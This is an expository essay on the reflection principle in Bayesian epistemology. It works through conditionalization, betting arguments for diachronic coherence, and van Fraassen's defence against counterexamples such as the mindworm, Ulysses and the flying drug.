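# Trusting one's future credences: the reflection principle and delegation to a future self

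## What it means to trust a future credence

The reflection principle is a proposed rule of rational belief that links a person's current confidence to the confidence she expects to have later. For example, if she supposes that she will be 60% confident of something tomorrow, then on that supposition she should be 60% confident of it now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named the principle and gave its best-known defence in 1984, and philosophers have argued since about when it holds. The question matters in practice because people often put off a judgement until after a test result or a night's sleep, which makes sense only if the later judgement deserves some trust. Forgetfulness, drink and prejudice are reasons to withhold that trust.

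### Credences and how evidence changes them

The reflection principle belongs to Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly people ought to believe things. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. One applies to the credences a person holds at a single moment. For any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, the credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim holds.

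Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow. Tonight she will hear a forecast, either "wet" or "dry", and she thinks the two equally likely. Her credences over the four possible combinations are these:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet forecast | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dry forecast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Her conditional credence in rain given a wet forecast, written P(rain | wet), is her credence in rain supposing the forecast is wet. In general, P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), so her conditional credence in rain is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 given a wet forecast and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 given a dry one.

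The other core norm, conditionalization, governs change over time. When an agent learns exactly E, meaning that E is everything she learned, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a procedure of zeroing and rescaling. When the agent hears "wet", she sets the bottom row of the table to zero and then multiplies each entry in the top row by 2 so that the row sums to 1. Rain goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and no rain from 0.2 to 0.4. Within that row, rain is still one and a half times as likely as no rain.

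A partition is a set of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which will turn out to be true, as with the two forecasts. An expectation is an average of possible values, each weighted by its probability. The agent's expectation of her later credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. This equals her current credence, even though she is sure that her credence after the forecast will be either 0.6 or 0.2.

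### Two forms of the principle

Write P0 for the agent's credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time. The conditional form of the reflection principle is

P0(A | P1(A) = x) = x

for every value x that she regards as a possible later credence. On the supposition that tonight she will have credence 0.6 in rain, her credence in rain is 0.6.

The expectation form is

P0(A) = the sum, over all possible x, of x × P0(P1(A) = x).

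In words, her current credence equals her expectation of her later credence. Spohn (2023) notes that he and the statistician Michael Goldstein had each proposed an almost equivalent rule before van Fraassen's paper.

The conditional form implies the expectation form if the agent is sure she will have some precise credence in A at the later time. By the law of total probability, P0(A) is the sum over x of P0(A | P1(A) = x) × P0(P1(A) = x). Under the conditional form, the first factor in each term equals x, so P0(A) is the sum over x of x × P0(P1(A) = x), which is the expectation form.

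For a single claim, the expectation form does not imply the conditional form. Imagine that a prankster will swap tonight's forecasts, so that the agent hears "wet" exactly when the station has issued "dry". She knows this now but will have forgotten it by tonight. Her later credence in rain will still be 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.4 and the expectation form holds. But the conditional form fails. If she ends up at 0.6, the real forecast is dry, so her current credence in rain, conditional on ending up at 0.6, should be 0.2, not 0.6.

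The expectation form implies the conditional form if it covers every quantity she can describe, including quantities that mention her later credences. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, used such a quantity to derive the conditional form from the more general principle that current opinion must lie within the range of later opinions one foresees. For rain, the quantity is a bet that gains 0.4 if it rains and loses 0.6 if it does not, but is void unless her later credence is 0.6. Tonight, if her credence is 0.6 and she knows that it is, she will value the bet at 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. If her credence is anything else, the bet is void and again worth 0. Since she is certain to value it at 0 later, she must value it at 0 now, which she does only if P0(rain | P1(rain) = 0.6) = 0.6. The victim of the prankster values it now at 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8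 × 0.6) = −0.2, so she foresees that her valuation of the bet will rise to 0, even though she foresees no drift in her opinion about rain.

### Why a conditionalizer satisfies both forms

Let E1, …, En be a partition, with each member having positive credence. Suppose the agent is certain that she will learn exactly the true member and will conditionalize on it, so that if Ei is true then P1(A) = P0(A | Ei). Pick a value x that P1(A) might take, and collect the members for which P0(A | Ei) = x. By her lights, P1(A) equals x if and only if one of these collected members is true. Therefore

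P0(A and P1(A) = x) = the sum over the collected members of P0(A | Ei) × P0(Ei) = x × P0(P1(A) = x).

Dividing both sides by P0(P1(A) = x) gives the conditional form, and the expectation form follows from it. Briggs (2009) gave a proof along these lines in *Distorted Reflection*. The proof holds however many pieces of evidence lead to the same credence. If two differently worded forecasts would both move the agent to 0.6, learning only that she will be at 0.6 doesn't tell her which one she will hear, but her credence given what she has learned is still 0.6, since it is an average of 0.6 and 0.6.

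The expectation form also follows directly, since the sum of P0(A | Ei) × P0(Ei) over the whole partition is P0(A). In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) take this to mean that merely thinking through an experiment's possible results gives no reason to change one's mind about the hypotheses. If it did, the original assignment of credences must have been faulty or incomplete.

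A person can trust her future credence and still think it will probably rise. In one of their examples, an analyst gives credence 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about a repeated trial. On the first, success and failure are equally likely. On the second, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. After five successes in a row, her credence in the second hypothesis is 16/19, or about 0.84. She thinks a sixth success is about 0.80 likely, and it would raise that credence to about 0.90. A failure, about 0.20 likely, would cut it to about 0.60. She is right to think her credence will probably rise, but she expects no change on average, because the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel exactly. The average change is also exactly zero if she looks ahead a hundred trials instead of one. Probability theorists call a process with this property a martingale,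 the mathematical model of a fair game.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is valid, so if someone can rationally violate the principle, at least one of the proof's assumptions must not hold in their case. Each counterexample that philosophers have proposed can be traced to one or more of these assumptions. The assumptions are stronger than they look, and the rain example illustrates what each one contributes.

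- The evidence is true. Suppose the agent will mishear half of all dry forecasts as wet, whatever the weather turns out to be. She will then reach credence 0.6 with probability 0.75, and on the supposition that she does, the chance of rain is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47.
- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe an agent who will learn that a fair coin landed heads if it does, but whose credences will stay put if it lands tails. Her possible evidence is either "heads" or nothing at all, and "nothing at all" does not exclude heads. Her credence in heads is 0.5, but her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This can happen if she will not know her own later credence. If she noticed that she was still unsure, she could infer tails.
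- She forgets nothing. A conditionalizer who is certain of something stays certain of it. An agent who has already heard "wet" and stands at 0.6, but who will forget the forecast by morning and slip back to 0.4, should not move to 0.4 now.
- She is certain that she will conditionalize. If she expects to overreact to a wet forecast and jump to 0.9, then her credence in rain, supposing that she reaches 0.9, should still be 0.6. Conditionalizing in fact is not enough; the proof needs her present certainty that she will. Briggs credits the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg with finding that van Fraassen's 1995 argument from conditionalization ran these two things together.
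- She knows her own present credences. The proof treats "P1(rain) = 0.6" and "the forecast is wet" as the same event. She can do that only if she knows that her present credence in rain given a wet forecast is 0.6.
- Her credences obey the probability axioms. On the usual reading this requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. That leaves no room for logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, which thinking alone can reduce.

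A must also be the same claim at both times, an assumption that is easy to miss because the notation doesn't show it. "It will rain tomorrow" can be true when said on Monday and false when said on Tuesday, so the proof is not enough for an agent who may lose track of the date.

### Agreeing, expecting no drift, and handing over the decision

Trusting a later self can mean three different things. The conditional form of the reflection principle expresses one of them, agreement, in which a person who learns what her later credence will be adopts it. Philosophers say that anyone who defers to a source of credences in this way treats it as an expert, a term that comes from Haim Gaifman. Spohn accepts this reading of the principle but limits it to cases in which the later self is better informed, since tiredness or brainwashing can leave her worse placed to judge than before. He also conditions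 on the entire set of later credences instead of just one, which gives a stronger principle that implies the usual one.

The expectation form requires a weaker kind of trust, which is only that one can't predict which way one's opinion will change. The prankster's victim trusts her later opinion about rain in this sense, but that trust is of very little use to her. She would be foolish to let her later self choose whether to carry an umbrella, because that self will be most inclined to carry one on the nights when rain is least likely.

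In the remaining sense, trusting a future credence means letting the later self decide. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) base their account of deference on this sense in *Deference Done Better*. They say that deferring to an expert means preferring that the expert's opinions, rather than one's own, settle any decision one might face, and they compare this to granting power of attorney. The expert supplies only the credences, while the aims remain one's own, so the worry that a later self may want different things is a separate issue.

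Dorst and colleagues report that if a better-informed later self is certain of her own credences, one would adopt those credences exactly when one can expect her to choose at least as well as one would now. But this equivalence holds only for deference on every question at once. Suppose an agent whose credence in rain is now 0.4 expects to respond too timidly to a forecast, moving to 0.5 if it is wet and 0.3 if it is dry, when the evidence warrants 0.6 and 0.2. She should not match those later credences. Yet for any decision that depends on rain alone, she does at least as well by waiting, because each later credence lies between 0.4 and the credence the forecast supports. Her timidity can leave her worse off when the stakes also depend on the forecast. Consider a bet that is void unless the forecast is wet, and otherwise wins $11 if there is no rain and loses $10 if there is. At credence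 0.5, her later self would accept it, expecting to gain 50 cents. By her present lights, the bet loses $1.60 on average given a wet forecast, so she would do better to refuse it tonight, before the forecast comes in.

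## The 1984 argument that distrusting one's future credences leads to sure loss

The proof from conditionalization covers only agents who are certain that they will respond to evidence correctly. Van Fraassen's argument in *Belief and the Will* (1984) also covers agents who lack this certainty, whatever will cause their later credences. It concludes that anyone who violates the reflection principle regards a series of bets as fair even though together they are certain to lose her money. In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher credits the argument jointly to van Fraassen and Goldstein, whose *The Prevision of a Prevision* appeared in 1983.

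### Fair prices and sure loss at one time

Sure-loss arguments treat credences as prices. If an agent's credence in rain is 0.4, she regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she will buy or sell at that price. Suppose her credence in no rain is 0.5, so the two credences sum to 0.9. A bookmaker can then buy a rain ticket from her for 40 cents and a no-rain ticket for 50 cents. She takes in 90 cents and must pay out $1 on one ticket or the other, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. The bookmaker needs to know no more about the weather than she does. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* traces this kind of argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it in work published in the 1930s to defend the axioms of probability.

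A conditional credence also sets a price for a bet. In the earlier example, the agent's credence in rain given a wet forecast was 0.6. She would therefore pay 60 cents for a called-off bet, a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast is wet and it rains, pays nothing if the forecast is wet but it doesn't rain, and refunds her 60 cents if the forecast is dry. Two simpler tickets together give the same payoffs. One pays $1 if the forecast is wet and it rains, and the other pays 60 cents if the forecast is dry. She values each at 30 cents, so 60 cents is the only price for the called-off bet that is consistent with her other prices.

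She sets all of these prices today. Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, credit the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing that today's prices place no limit on what she will pay for a rain ticket after she has heard "wet". The bookmaker has to trade with her both today and after she hears the forecast to connect her credences at the two times.

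### Goldstein's price for a later price

Losing money over two days is not necessarily irrational. Fuchs and Schack give the example of an investor who buys 500 shares at $20, reconsiders overnight and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but he sold to avoid losing more. Buying would have been foolish, though, if he had been certain on the first day that he would value the shares at $18 on the second. A sure-loss argument across times therefore requires that each trade seem fair to the agent when she makes it, and that she can tell at the outset that the whole series will lose money. The argument also assumes that she does not care when she receives a given sum.

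People are seldom certain of their later valuations, so Goldstein treated a later valuation as another unknown quantity that the agent can price now. De Finetti called such a price a prevision. An agent's prevision, in dollars, of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true is her credence in A. Goldstein showed that an agent's present prevision of any quantity must equal her present prevision of her later prevision of it. For a single claim, this is the expectation form of the reflection principle.

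An agent who violates the expectation form can lose money whatever happens. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.4 but her expectation of tonight's credence is 0.5. The bookmaker buys a rain ticket from her for 40 cents. He also sells her, for 50 cents, a contract that will pay her tonight whatever price she then puts on a rain ticket. Tonight she uses that payment to buy a rain ticket from him at her new price. This ticket cancels the one she sold, so she loses 10 cents whatever her new credence is.

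In later lecture slides, Goldstein, in *Temporal coherence*, reaches the same result without a bookmaker. Suppose that the agent has to name a number for an uncertain quantity Z and will pay a penalty proportional to the square of her error. Goldstein defines her expectation of Z as the number she would choose to name. Tonight she will choose E1(Z), and she will not then prefer to name E1(Z) + c, for any fixed number c. Goldstein assumes that if she knows she will not prefer an option later, she should not strictly prefer it now. Writing E0 for her present expectation, this gives

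E0[(Z − E1(Z))²] ≤ E0[(Z − E1(Z) − c)²].

Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling leaves 2c × E0(Z − E1(Z)) ≤ c². This can hold for every c, positive or negative, only if E0(Z − E1(Z)) = 0, so her present expectation of Z must equal her present expectation of E1(Z).

Goldstein calls his assumption the temporal sure preference principle. He says it will often seem reasonable but is not a requirement of rationality, since Doctor Jekyll may think his judgements as Mister Hyde will be worse than his present ones. This is more cautious than the position Maher attributes to the 1983 paper, that rationality requires reflection. Troffaes and Goldstein, in *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, explain why the principle uses later beliefs to guide present ones and not the reverse. Present beliefs can't determine later ones, because new information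 may arrive in the meantime. Later beliefs will take that information into account, so they are better suited to guide present ones.

Fuchs and Schack derive Goldstein's condition from van Fraassen's, whereas Maher calls Goldstein's the stronger of the two. These descriptions are compatible, because Goldstein's condition, which concerns expectations, is weaker than van Fraassen's only when it is limited to a single claim.

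### Van Fraassen's betting strategy

Van Fraassen's bets are aimed at the conditional form. Suppose that, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be 0.20, the agent's present credence in A is 0.40. The reflection principle says that it should be 0.20. Suppose also that she gives the supposition a probability of 0.25. The bookmaker offers her these trades:

1. Now, she pays 40 cents for a called-off bet that pays $1 if A is true. If her later credence is anything other than 0.20, she gets her 40 cents back.
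2. Now, she also pays 3 cents for a side bet that pays 12 cents if her later credence is 0.20.
3. Later, if her credence is 0.20, she sells the bet on A back to the bookmaker for 20 cents.

The table shows her gain or loss, in cents, in each possible case.

| | Later credence 0.20, A true | Later credence 0.20, A false | Any other later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet | +60 | −40 | 0 |
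| Side bet | +9 | +9 | −3 |
| Later sale | −80 | +20 | no sale |
| Total | −11 | −11 | −3 |

She thinks each trade is fair when she makes it. She values the called-off bet at 40 cents, 3 cents is fair for what she considers a one-in-four chance of 12 cents, and by the time she sells the bet on A she values it at 20 cents. Yet she loses 11 cents if the supposition holds and 3 cents if it fails. Whether A is true makes no difference, because she no longer has a bet on it.

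The side bet makes the loss certain. Without it, she would lose 20 cents if the supposition held and break even otherwise. The exact size of the side bet isn't important. If it paid 20 cents and cost 5, she would lose 5 cents in every case. In general, if d is the gap between her conditional credence and the later credence, and p is the probability she gives the supposition, then a side bet that pays d dollars and costs p × d makes her lose p × d whatever happens. The loss may be tiny, but it is never zero as long as she violates the principle for a credence she thinks she might have.

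If her conditional credence is too low, the bookmaker reverses the trades on A. At a conditional credence of 0.10, for example, she would sell him the called-off bet for 10 cents and later buy it back for 20. She would still buy a side bet on the supposition, though a smaller one.

Maher combines the opening bets into one, which avoids assuming that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. With the numbers used here, the combined bet gains 69 cents if the supposition holds and A is true, loses 31 cents if the supposition holds and A is false, and loses 3 cents if the supposition fails. Its expected value by her present credences is 0.25 × (0.4 × 69 − 0.6 × 31) − 0.75 × 3 = 0, so she regards it as fair by itself. The bookmaker still has to know, when the time comes, whether her credence is 0.20, and Rescorla notes that the loss isn't certain if the bookmaker can be mistaken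 about this.

Similar trades yield an argument for conditionalization. Rescorla credits the argument to David Lewis, whose proof Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the agent's credence in rain given a wet forecast is 0.6, but she is certain that she will move to 0.9 if the forecast is wet. She sells a bet on rain for 60 cents, to be called off if the forecast is dry, and buys it back for 90 cents if the forecast is wet. If she also pays 10 cents for a side bet that pays 20 cents on a wet forecast, she loses 20 cents if the forecast is wet and 10 cents if it is dry.

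These arguments constrain an agent's current beliefs about her later credences, but not the later credences themselves. Fuchs and Schack illustrate this with a physicist who records the polarization of 4,000 photons as a string of zeros and ones, with about 2,000 of each. If he conditionalized his original credences on the string, he would bet at nearly even odds on the next digit. But he notices that the string matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π and becomes 99% confident that the next digit will match too. Fuchs and Schack argue that this jump is not incoherent, because the betting argument for conditionalization applies only if he was certain beforehand how he would respond to such a string, and he had never considered that one might occur.

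The argument for reflection also applies regardless of where the later credence comes from. The agent loses her 11 cents whether a reliable forecast or a drug brings her credence down to 0.20. This makes van Fraassen's conclusion general but also hard to believe. Some philosophers reply that being open to a sure loss need not show irrationality, and by 1995 van Fraassen himself no longer relied on betting arguments. Quantum Bayesians, who treat the probabilities in quantum mechanics as an agent's degrees of belief, still use them, and Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, derives both forms of the principle from bets.

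### Credences as commitments

Van Fraassen recognized in 1984 that the principle seemed implausible, and he tried to make it seem less so with an account of what people do when they state their credences. He held that a person who says "I am 60% confident of rain" is taking on a commitment, as she would in making a promise. He called this view voluntarism and opposed it to descriptivism, on which she is reporting a fact about her own mind, as she might report a headache.

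If descriptivism is right, it is hard to see why every rational person should satisfy the reflection principle. Someone might say, "If I become 60% confident of rain, rain will be only 20% likely." On the descriptive reading, she has combined a prediction about her psychology with an opinion about the weather, and both could be correct. Van Fraassen thought voluntarism exposes a fault in her statement. As Maher recounts the argument, a person would undermine her own integrity if she said that she might not marry someone even if she promised to. Van Fraassen held that she also undermines it if she won't stand behind a credence on the supposition that she will come to hold it.

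Maher agrees that a credence involves a commitment, but denies that violating the principle resembles breaking a promise. A person who thinks A more likely than not is committed to preferring a $1 ticket on A to a $1 ticket against it, if someone offers her the choice now. She isn't committed to making that choice forever, and she can change her mind without breaking a promise. If she violates the reflection principle, she can still expect to act on whatever credences she has at the time, but she declines to endorse those credences today. Maher instead compares her to someone who says it would be foolish of her to decide to marry a certain suitor, which she can say without compromising her integrity.

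This reply seems right. If someone makes a promise on Monday, it binds her on Tuesday. A commitment she will make on Tuesday would support the reflection principle only if it already bound her on Monday, and promises don't bind people before they are made.

Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, also doubt that voluntarism helps. They set aside whether the betting argument succeeds and ask how to interpret the principle. They conclude that descriptivism can make sense of it and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to do so. A descriptivist might accept the principle by treating tonight's credence as a fact about herself that is evidence about the weather, like a barometer reading. She would then have reason to follow that credence as long as she expected to respond correctly to the forecast.

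Green and Hitchcock's conclusion would undercut van Fraassen's use of the reflection principle to support voluntarism. If descriptivists can accept the principle too, its truth gives them no reason to change their view. Green and Hitchcock are more favourable to the principle itself, arguing that it is less counterintuitive than it looks and that, when it is properly interpreted, it is still open whether the cases David Christensen and others raised against it are real counterexamples.

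## Counterexamples and van Fraassen's defence, 1987 to 1995

In the cases that Christensen and others raised against the reflection principle, someone can tell in advance that she will come to hold an opinion because of something other than good evidence. She then has no reason to adopt that opinion now.

### Foreseeing a corrupted opinion

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms imagines that Khan, the villain of a *Star Trek* film, is about to put a mindworm into a prisoner's brain. She firmly believes that the worm will make her conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the experiment is the weather forecast from the earlier example, the worm will leave her with the same reversed credences as the prankster's victim, so the conditional form fails for her too. Unlike the prankster, the worm changes her response to the evidence and leaves the evidence itself alone.

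Skyrms used the case to examine a theorem about the value of free information, not to object to the reflection principle. The theorem's proof assumes that the decision maker is certain she will conditionalize, and the prisoner lacks that certainty. Skyrms used the conditional form of the principle to identify changes of mind that a person regards as legitimate ways of acquiring information.

Van Fraassen named the general problem after Ulysses, who is tied to the mast when his ship passes the Sirens so that he can't act on the opinion he will form when he hears them. Ulysses now believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects that once he hears the song he will think that course leads to peace and happiness. His values will change too, since he will come to prize the song above his safety, but the change in belief is enough to create a problem for the principle,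 because even supposing that he will be confident the course is a good one, he is confident now that it is deadly.

Christensen, who also rejected the betting argument, proposed the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take it tomorrow. Write F for the claim that she will be able to fly tomorrow night. Her credence in F is now one in a million. If she takes the drug it will rise to 0.99, and otherwise it will stay where it is. She knows that the drug changes only what people believe about flying, so supposing that she takes it makes no difference to her present credence in F. Since she could reach 0.99 only by taking the drug,

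P0(F | P1(F) = 0.99) = 0.000001.

The conditional form of the reflection principle says that this number should be 0.99.

She could obey the principle in two ways, and both are absurd. If she still thinks there is an even chance that she will take the drug, her credence in F must be at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. While sober, she would have to be about as confident that she will be able to fly as that a coin will land heads. Or she could keep her credence in F at one in a million. But F can't be less likely than the combination of F and her later having a credence of 0.99 in F, so the probability she gives to having that later credence could be at most 0.000001/0.99, or about one in a million. She would have to be almost certain that she won't take the drug or that it won't work, even with the pill in her hand.

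Maher showed that obeying the principle would also lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. At a credence of 1/2 she expects to lose 50 cents, so she declines. A free and harmless drug would make her certain of the outcome, and she thinks it equally likely to make her certain of heads or of tails. If she satisfies the reflection principle, she is sure now that whatever bet she makes after taking the drug will win. She therefore expects to gain $1 by taking the drug and betting, so she takes it. But betting after taking the drug is no better than picking a side at random.

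### A forecaster whose next forecast is predictable

In 1995 van Fraassen defended the principle without revising it. He set out to show that Ulysses, if he is rational, does not violate it. He set the betting argument aside because it depends on a simple model of decision-making, and he thought it should be possible to discuss opinion without taking on the problems of decision theory. He argued instead for general reflection, which says that a person's current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have about it at a given later time. This applies to vague opinions as well as precise ones. For example, someone may think only that rain is between two and three times as likely as not, which puts her credence somewhere from 2/3 to 3/4.

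His main argument concerns a weather forecaster called Piero. Piero bases his 6 p.m. forecast on 48 hours of data, then revises it overnight for the 8 a.m. news. He has written up his procedures in a training manual. One evening he gives a 50% chance of rain for the next day. Someone who checks the manual against every kind of data that could arrive overnight finds that the morning forecast will be below 20% in every case. One can see that Piero's procedures are defective without knowing whether it will rain.

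Van Fraassen explained the defect by looking at how people use forecasts. A listener deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather wait for the morning forecast. If she can't wait, she relies on the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. Piero's evening forecast is a bad estimate, because his procedures guarantee that the figure will fall by more than 30 percentage points.

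The defect would also show up in Piero's record. Over a hundred such days, his evening forecasts would be accurate only if it rained on about 50 of them, and his morning forecasts only if it rained on fewer than 20. At least one set of forecasts must be badly off, however often it rains. A good forecaster may have a bad run by chance, but Piero's manual guarantees one. Van Fraassen thought that a professional who learned this about his own forecasts could not be indifferent to it, even if nobody ever bet against him.

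The argument doesn't depend on numerical credences. Piero's father, Pierone, has beliefs without numerical credences, and he has rules about how he may change them. Suppose he believes the winter will be either wet or snowy, but his rules will make him rule out a snowy winter within a month, whatever he observes. If the winter is going to be snowy, he has a true belief now and will inevitably replace it with a false one. Pierone could reply that a snowy winter was never possible, but then he should not have included it among the possibilities.

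General reflection does not require much confidence in one's later self. Piero may give a 50% chance of rain if he thinks the morning forecast could be 10% or 90%. It also lets a person expect to be overconfident or to come across misleading evidence, since these possibilities widen the range of opinions she foresees. Vague opinions give her further room. Van Fraassen imagined reading a convincing article and having a credence of 0.98 that croissants are healthy, while knowing that he often changed his mind about such things. If he expected to have a precise credence later, its average would probably be well below 0.98. But he might instead conclude only that croissants are at least one-ninth as likely to be healthy as not. That opinion covers everything from 0.1 to 1, so it doesn't conflict with 0.98. He treated forgetting in a similar way. Allowing vague opinions makes the principle easier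 to satisfy but less informative, because a very vague later opinion places almost no limit on the present one.

Piero can repair his forecasts by either lowering the evening figure or rewriting the manual. A person who is certain to take Christensen's drug can't change how it works, and it would be absurd for her to raise her present credence to 0.99. The forecaster argument is therefore strong when people control how their opinions will change, and much weaker when they don't. This limit fits van Fraassen's own account of the argument. He said that violating general reflection is a symptom of a deeper defect, that the person can't regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her opinions.

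### From general reflection to the conditional form

General reflection at first seems too weak to rule out the credences of the woman who has an even chance of taking the drug. She foresees a later credence in F of either one in a million or 0.99, and her present credence is within that range, at its bottom. The principle becomes much stronger once it also covers her expectations of other quantities, such as the payoff of the bet on rain that was void unless her later credence was 0.6.

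Van Fraassen's derivation generalizes that bet to any claim A and any possible later credence x. Let X be the claim that P1(A) = x, and let q be 1 − x if X and A are both true, −x if X is true and A is false, and 0 if X is false. As with the bet on rain, the agent is certain that she will later expect q to be 0, so general reflection requires her present expectation of q to be 0 as well:

0 = (1 − x) × P0(A and X) − x × P0(not-A and X) = P0(A and X) − x × P0(X).

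Dividing by P0(X) gives the conditional form, P0(A | X) = x. For the woman who may take the drug, A is F and x is 0.99, and her present expectation of q is about −0.495. She knows that she will later expect q to be 0, so she violates general reflection after all.

The derivation assumes that the agent has precise credences, can form opinions about her later opinions, and is always right about her current credences. Van Fraassen acknowledged a related objection from the philosopher Brad Armendt. Piero forecasts the weather, and the story doesn't require him to have any opinions about his own forecasts. The derivation therefore needs a further assumption, that general reflection holds for quantities like q, which depend on the agent's later credences. This is a gap in the argument, because the derivation uses q to get from a modest rule about ranges to the principle that the drug case challenges.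 Van Fraassen granted that first-person claims about the future might cause trouble here, but he thought that their special character would then support the rest of his defence.

### The comparison with Moore's paradox

After giving up the betting argument, van Fraassen needed another explanation of what is wrong with violating the principle. He compared such violations to Moore's paradox, a puzzle about sentences such as "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow." This sentence could be true, and a neighbour could coherently believe the same thing about the speaker, but the speaker can't coherently believe it. Van Fraassen concluded that an opinion can be incoherent even when its content could be true.

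The conditional form rules out a probabilistic version of the same sentence if the "later" time is the present. It implies that

P(A and my credence in A is x) = x × P(my credence in A is x),

which can be no greater than x. So a person can't be 90% confident of the conjunction "it will rain, and my credence in rain is 0.2". Her credence in it can be at most 0.2.

The future version is less convincing. The conditional form implies that nobody can have a credence above 0.01 in the sentence "Tomorrow I will be 99% confident that I can fly, and I will be unable to." Yet someone about to take the drug has good reason to believe it, and it doesn't sound paradoxical when she says it. Van Fraassen recognized that Moore's paradox concerns only current opinion, so he needed a reason to extend the diagnosis to later opinions.

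Van Fraassen based his defence on the difference between forming an intention and predicting one's own behaviour. Someone might answer a marriage proposal by saying that she fully intends to marry, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. She may be sincere and right about the statistics, but by treating her intention as evidence for a forecast, she has stopped speaking as someone who has decided. Van Fraassen thought that people can't take a purely statistical view of their future opinions either. In his view, if an onlooker tells Ulysses that the Sirens' song will give him a false belief, Ulysses can't simply add this to his other opinions. He must resolve to prove the onlooker wrong, give up managing his opinions rationally, or conclude that he won't have a genuine opinion on the matter while the song lasts.

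### Disability and integrity

This line of thought led van Fraassen to think that every proposed counterexample faces a dilemma. Either the later state isn't really the person's own opinion, or she can still manage her opinions and is committed to doing so rationally.

The argument that the later state is not an opinion starts with someone who is sure that she will be dead tomorrow and that the dead have no opinions. She can't violate the principle with respect to tomorrow's opinions, and neither can someone who expects to be in a coma. Van Fraassen extended the point to people who can still speak. A person who talks in her sleep, or repeats what a torturer dictates or a hypnotist has planted, is not expressing her own opinion, however convinced she sounds. If the drug has a similar effect, the woman who takes it will say that she can fly but will not have a credence of 0.99 that she can.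 Her present credence in the claim P1(F) = 0.99 is then 0, so her credence conditional on that claim is undefined and she does not violate the principle. The same argument applies to the mindworm.

Drunkenness is a harder case for van Fraassen's defence. He described someone who has drunk heavily over a meal and speaks confidently of his ability to drive home. Maher's main example is a person who is sure that after ten drinks he won't be able to drive safely but will think he can. Maher had already considered the reply that the drunk person would be someone else. He called it a desperate move, since nobody believes that ten drinks destroy a person's identity. Van Fraassen's version of the reply doesn't require a change of identity, because the same person can exist without having an opinion. But a drunk man who reaches for his keys and plans his route home certainly seems to believe that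 he can drive.

Van Fraassen also objected that Maher's example is unrealistic, since alcohol sometimes makes people underconfident or depressed. This objection helps defend general reflection about driving, because it widens the range of opinions the drinker foresees, but it doesn't help defend the conditional form. Even if the drinker is unlikely to become overconfident, he should not trust his later certainty on the supposition that he does. Van Fraassen admitted that there is a slippery slope from examples like this to more ordinary ones that the appeal to disability doesn't clearly cover.

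Van Fraassen applied the appeal to integrity to people who remain in control. Suppose a colleague asks the person who runs a department's cookie fund whether she will pocket some of the money. She will say no, without estimating a probability from how past treasurers behaved. If the colleague then asks what she would do if she began to feel strange urges to take it, her answer should still express a commitment to resist them.

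Van Fraassen's corresponding case about belief involves a scientist whose team has established that a dietary deficiency causes belief in philosophical materialism, a finding he borrowed from graffiti at Princeton. She is not a materialist, but she has learned that her own diet will be deficient in this way for the next five years. She therefore seems to have scientific grounds for expecting to hold an opinion she now thinks is wrong. Van Fraassen said she should first resolve to change her mind about materialism only for good reasons. She may come to feel more sympathy for materialism, but she doesn't have to treat that feeling as her considered opinion. He compared her to people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains. When their chilblains worsen, they start to require more pain before predicting rain, often without deliberate calculation.

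If the scientist can correct for her diet in this way, she no longer expects to hold a diet-induced opinion, and she can satisfy the reflection principle without moving towards materialism now. If the deficiency also leaves her unable to make the correction, van Fraassen would say that she has lost control and that her later pronouncements are only a parody of opinion. Likewise, in the drug case, a mild dose might make the woman feel able to fly, but she could recognize the feeling as an effect of the drug and disregard it. A strong dose would leave her unable to do this, and she would count as disabled.

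Van Fraassen also used integrity to answer Maher's argument about the coin. He argued that a person who thinks a way of changing her mind is likely to make her judgements less accurate is already committed to avoiding it, so she has no reason to seek out the drug. In another of Maher's examples, the drug makes people certain that pigs can fly, and a superior being gives eternal bliss to everyone who is certain of this. Van Fraassen replied that taking the drug would be an abdication from reason for the sake of profit, though an understandable one.

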